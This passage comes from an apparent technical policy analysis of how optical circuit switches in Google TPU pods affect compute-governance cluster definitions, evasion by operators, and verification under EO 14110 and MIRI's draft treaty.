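The main drawback is in scheduling. If each group had four idle cubes, a job that needed eight would have to wait. No slice could exceed 2,048 chips, which would have ruled out the 3,072-chip slices in Google's 2022 sample. The parties to an agreement might want that limit, but if they later allowed a larger run, technicians would have to recable the pod.

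**Attested control software.** A standing limit in the switches' own software is the cheapest option because the cabling stays as it is, and the verifier could approve a new division of the pod in minutes. But the limit would depend on the switch's keys, firmware and calibration, and a one-second failure could be enough to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether anyone can build remotely adjustable limits for AI chips without creating a way around them, and the same question applies to optical switches.

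The chips could also enforce the boundary themselves. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and controlling which chips receive the keys. If the operator turned a mirror towards the wrong group, the light would arrive but the receiving chips could not decrypt the data. This would protect the boundary even if the operator controlled every switch. It would probably require new hardware, since TPUs do not seem to encrypt the links between them. Each replacement chip would also need authorisation before it could join its group.

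Separate switches seem best for a boundary that must last for years, while control software suits one that changes often. An operator could combine them, using cabling to divide the pod into a few large groups and software to subdivide those groups.

### What an optical switch does better

Although mirrors are easy to move, an optical boundary has an advantage over a rule in a packet switch. If a packet switch serves two groups of chips, a wrong rule or a software fault could let packets cross between them without any visible change. In an optical switch, two groups with no circuit between them have no path for data, whatever packets their chips send. To this extent, Google's claim that its slices are "air gapped" is sound.

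In a related point about taps, Cankaya argues that a wire's location gives firmer assurance than the addresses in packets. An optical circuit falls between the two because software chooses it, as with a packet rule, but the result is a physical position that a camera can photograph.

A bandwidth limit of 1 Mb/s leaves a small channel between groups, and better training methods may make more use of it each year. An open circuit leaves no such channel on the direct links between chips, although better training methods could still make more use of the slow connection through the hosts.

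The two-position switch that Scher and Thiergart propose could be an optical circuit switch that connects a group's hosts to a fast network while they load a model and to a slow one the rest of the time. But an inspector could not tell the position of a mirror-based switch from the outside. A robotic patch panel might be better, because an ordinary security camera can record its plugs. It is slow, but that hardly matters for a change that happens every 48 hours.

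## Whether switchable fabrics make clusters easier to split or hide

An operator can turn one group of linked TPUs into two, or two into one, by moving mirrors. This complicates any rule that applies only to clusters above a certain size, because the rule has to define a cluster. Two detailed definitions are useful test cases, one from a US reporting requirement that is no longer in force and one from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superhuman AI.

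### Two definitions of a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including each one's location and total computing power. Until the department set its own conditions, the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) applied to clusters that met three tests:

- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
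- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- For training AI, they had "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second".

"Transitively" means that machines can count as connected through other machines. If A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no link joins them directly.

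In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of the rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they had acquired, developed or come to possess such a cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the bureau does not seem to have issued a final rule. Later papers sometimes confuse the order with the proposed rule. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, for example, gives 300 Gbit/s as the speed in both.

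MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a far lower threshold, defining a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they "are physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Governments would have to place all covered clusters in declared, monitored facilities.

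In April 2026, MIRI proposed that the treaty also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still gives the threshold as 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty is only a proposal.

No rule now in force appears to define a cluster by the links between its chips. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 instead set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ respectively.

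### One pod under both definitions

Among Google's older pods, a TPU v4 pod can perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16-bit precision and a TPU v5p pod about 4.1 × 10¹⁸, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A data centre would therefore need 89 v4 pods or 25 v5p pods to reach the order's threshold. Newer pods come closer, and a pod of 9,600 chips would reach it alone if each chip were about ten times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision.

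A data centre with 25 v5p pods would have 224,000 chips. The operator might run each pod as a single slice, divide it into many small ones, or leave its cubes idle. In each case, the host machines normally stay on the data centre network. If that network is fast enough, the whole site is one cluster under the order, regardless of the port maps inside the pods. Idle cubes count too, because the order measured theoretical capacity rather than use.

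However, the order did not define "data center networking", and an operator might argue that the term excludes the direct links between TPUs. If the order counted only the ordinary network, the optical switches inside the pods would be irrelevant. Under a rule that counted only the direct links, the port map could determine whether a pod was reportable. A pod slightly above the threshold would be reportable as one slice, but splitting it in half would make it two clusters below the threshold.

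The result is simpler under the draft treaty. A single v4 cube has the computing capacity of about 17.8 H100s, which puts it above the threshold for a covered cluster by itself. Optical switches connect whole cubes, so no port map could divide a pod into pieces below that threshold. Co-location would also be enough to make the pod one cluster, whether the operator ran it as one slice, ran it as many slices or left the cubes idle. The draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

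### Three meanings of "connected"

A rule based on direct links between chips would have to specify when those links must exist. The table shows the largest cluster in a v4 pod of 4,096 chips under three meanings of "connected".

| How the operator runs the pod | Joined now | Joined at any time in the period | Able to be joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slice of 64 cubes | 4,096 chips | 4,096 | 4,096 |
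| Eight slices of eight cubes | 512 | 512 to 4,096, depending on earlier jobs | 4,096 |
| 64 idle cubes with no circuits between them | 64 | 64 to 4,096, depending on earlier jobs | 4,096 |

"Joined now" is perhaps the most natural reading of "connected", but the answer could change soon after it is reported. The draft treaty has the same difficulty, because it requires governments to register the "associated interconnects" of their chips and update the register at least every 90 days. A pod that makes 40,000 connection changes a day would make about 3.6 million in that time, so a port map in the register would soon be out of date. Registering which fibres lead to which switches would be more useful, since that changes only when technicians move the fibres.

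Counting cubes as one cluster if they were **joined at any time in the period** is closer to what a limit on training runs is meant to control. A verifier would need a history of the pod, such as a log of its port maps or a statement for each job. The rule would also have to specify whether connections carry over from one job to the next. Suppose cube A shares a slice with cube B on Monday, and B shares one with C on Tuesday. If "transitively connected" applied across the whole period, A and C would be in the same cluster even if they had never shared a slice.

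Ordinary scheduling could then make almost any pod look like one large machine. If a scheduler paired cubes at random, it would take about 150 pairings on average to link all 64. Real schedules are not random, but a busy pod would probably link all its cubes within days. Counting only the circuits that exist at the same moment would avoid this, but it would miss fabrics that rewire while a model trains. The best test is probably whether the chips worked on the same job.

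If a cluster is defined as chips that are able to be joined, the definition needs a limit, because technicians with enough fibre could connect almost anything. A workable definition would count all the chips that the operator could join by software, without anyone moving a cable. Changing the switches' port map would not change the count, however fast the switches were. An inspector could work out the cluster's size from the cabling, then check that the cabling stayed the same.

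Both definitions contain language that suggests covering chips that could be joined. The order applied to companies with a "potential large-scale computing cluster", and the draft treaty forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to take them outside the definition. If the definition covered chips that could be joined, changing a port map would never take them outside it.

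The disadvantage of this meaning is that it treats unrelated customers as part of one cluster. In Google's sample from November 2022, 43% of slices had 64 chips or fewer. A customer using one of those slices would count as part of a 4,096-chip cluster, even though the slice has no direct link to most of it.

How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. Under a reporting rule, the company that owns the pod could report it once, and its customers would not have to report anything. Under a limit of, say, 1,024 chips per cluster, the operator could not run a standard pod, even if each customer used only one rack. It would have to divide the cubes between separate sets of switches, which would make jobs harder to schedule.

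The count can also become very large if a rule includes the networks between pods, because many pods would then be treated as one cluster. That seems right for a reporting rule, since a single training run can span several pods. For a limit on training runs, counting the chips that worked on the same job would be better, even though the evidence is harder to collect.

### Reporting one large cluster as several small ones

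Optical switches would make clusters easier to split or hide under a rule that counted only the direct chip-to-chip links in place on the reporting date. The draft treaty does not work that way, and the executive order probably did not either. Most of the risk comes from poor wording, which governments can avoid when they write the rule.

The order's single-data-centre condition left a more obvious gap. Some fibres in Google's optically switched network are several hundred metres long, so one network can serve neighbouring buildings. If each building counted as a separate data centre, the order would have treated the machines in each building as a separate cluster, however fast the links between them. The 2024 proposal would have closed this gap. Packet-switched networks can also span buildings, so the problem is not specific to optical switches.

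A developer could also divide its chips between many small sites and connect them over the internet. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The simulation estimates how much hardware the developer would need to exceed various legal thresholds, assuming that each site stays at or below the draft treaty's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents and that a training run can last up to about two years.

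| Training computation | Rule with this threshold | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Draft treaty's prohibition | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

The cost rises steeply because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. The sites' copies of the model diverge between updates, and limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal for that much computation. The $3.8 billion system would perform 10²⁶ useful operations, but Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a well-designed centralised run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

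The lower figures are more reliable than the higher ones. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the largest scenarios have up to 250 times as many. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the draft treaty's limit and about 1/200 of California's threshold. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs. Still, the finding that many small sites could exceed the draft's limit requires little extrapolation.

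MIRI added its memory limit in response to this work. Rahman calculates that the limit would make a developer use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by roughly 50%. MIRI had earlier said that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that such a limit might be sufficient. If it isn't, governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but tracking chips would then be harder and more intrusive.

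None of this requires an optical circuit switch, and attesting the topology of declared pods would not reveal it. Rahman recommends chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, but considers monitoring internet traffic largely ineffective.

### Using part of a declared cluster for undeclared work

Optical switches make a more practical difference here because they let an operator assemble a slice from idle cubes anywhere in a pod in about 10 seconds. An Ironwood pod may normally have 1,024 spare chips. In a cluster with permanent cabling, idle chips in scattered racks might be too poorly connected for a large job.

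With a switchable fabric, fewer people would also need to know that a cluster had been rearranged. Rahman expects whistleblowers to be most effective against projects with many sites and staff, because every technician is a potential witness. To join cubes by hand, technicians would have to move dozens of fibres, but one engineer with access to the Pod Manager might be able to join them alone. This is an inference from how the system works, not a documented case.

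The amount of work that an operator could hide depends on the rule. Suppose the chips in Google's older pods run at half their maximum speed:

- One v4 cube would reach 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires monitoring, in about 13 days.
- A tenth of a v4 pod would reach the draft's prohibition at 10²⁴ in about seven months.
- A full v5p pod would need about a year and a half to reach 10²⁶.

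A few unaccounted-for cubes would therefore be a serious problem under the draft treaty but would hardly matter under a rule covering only the largest training runs. Newer chips would shorten all these times.

Inspections alone would not solve the problem. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of arriving at an international airport. That might be quick enough for them to find undeclared chips or cables, but they would need evidence from before the visit to check the port map.

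Some of that evidence already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies record each customer's chip-hours, network layout and power consumption, mainly for billing and maintenance. These records could reveal a customer's undeclared work, but they are much weaker evidence against the cloud company itself. Software can also classify jobs from measurements such as power and network use. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tried it against operators who disguise their work.

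Power meters on each rack might be more useful. The same paper warns that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from other demanding work, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. But a verifier checking a supposedly idle cube would not need to make that distinction, because the operator would have to explain a week of nearly full power whatever the chips were computing. This check would not depend on the port map, though the verifier would need to control the meters.

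Power readings would not help if the operator declared one job and ran another on the same chips. Packet-switched clusters have the same weakness. Overall, optical switching makes undeclared work somewhat easier to organise, but a verifier who accounts for every chip's time could offset most of that advantage.

### Concealing a whole site

Optical switches do little to hide a data centre. Jouppi and colleagues report that the switches and associated optics account for less than 5% of a TPU v4 system's cost and less than 3% of its power. The 48 switches in a pod together draw at most about 5 kilowatts. A site that uses them still needs nearly all the same chips, electricity, cooling and floor space.

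The site's size largely determines how easily others could find it. The table compares the draft treaty's rough assessments with the computing capacity of Google's older pods.

| Size in H100-equivalents | How hard it would be to find | Similar TPU system |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 24 v5p pods |
| 10,000 | Probably also fairly easy | Two or three v5p pods |
| 1,000 | Unclear | One v4 pod |
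| Below 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Up to five v4 cubes |

These informed but untested guesses suggest that intelligence agencies could probably find a large optically switched site but might miss a single older pod in an ordinary-looking building. An equally powerful group of GPUs on packet switches would be about as hard to find.

Electricity use and heat are the most obvious signs of an undeclared data centre, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists power metering and infrared imaging among the ways to detect one. Smaller systems are less conspicuous. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, no more than a large commercial building might use.

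Chip purchases may therefore be the best evidence for smaller sites, because the supply chain is narrow. According to the draft treaty, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Google's records should show where most TPUs went, though they would be less useful to a verifier who suspected Google. The draft therefore proposes monitoring chips from the factory onwards, with at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves them.

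### Whether buying the switches would leave a trace

Purchases of optical switches could provide another clue, but probably a weak one. An order for 48 large switches would have stood out when the market was small and specialised, but the market is now worth billions of dollars a year, and such an order could easily be for an ordinary data centre network.

Quantity is another reason to track chips rather than switches. Manufacturers produced only about 10,000 switches in 2023, but that would be enough for roughly 200 TPU pods. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and about 48 switches, so someone hiding a pod would have to account for far more chips than switches. Google also designs its own switches, so its largest purchases may appear only as orders for mirrors, lenses and other parts.

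A register of switches would be more useful at declared sites. The draft treaty includes networking equipment in its definition of AI hardware, but its rules on serial numbers and advance notice of transfers apply only to chips. Recording serial numbers for the 48 switches in each pod would take little effort. If a site had 96 switches but only enough declared cubes for 48, an inspector would have good reason to ask what the others were for. Finding no optical switches would be much weaker evidence, because technicians can also join cubes permanently with ordinary fibres.
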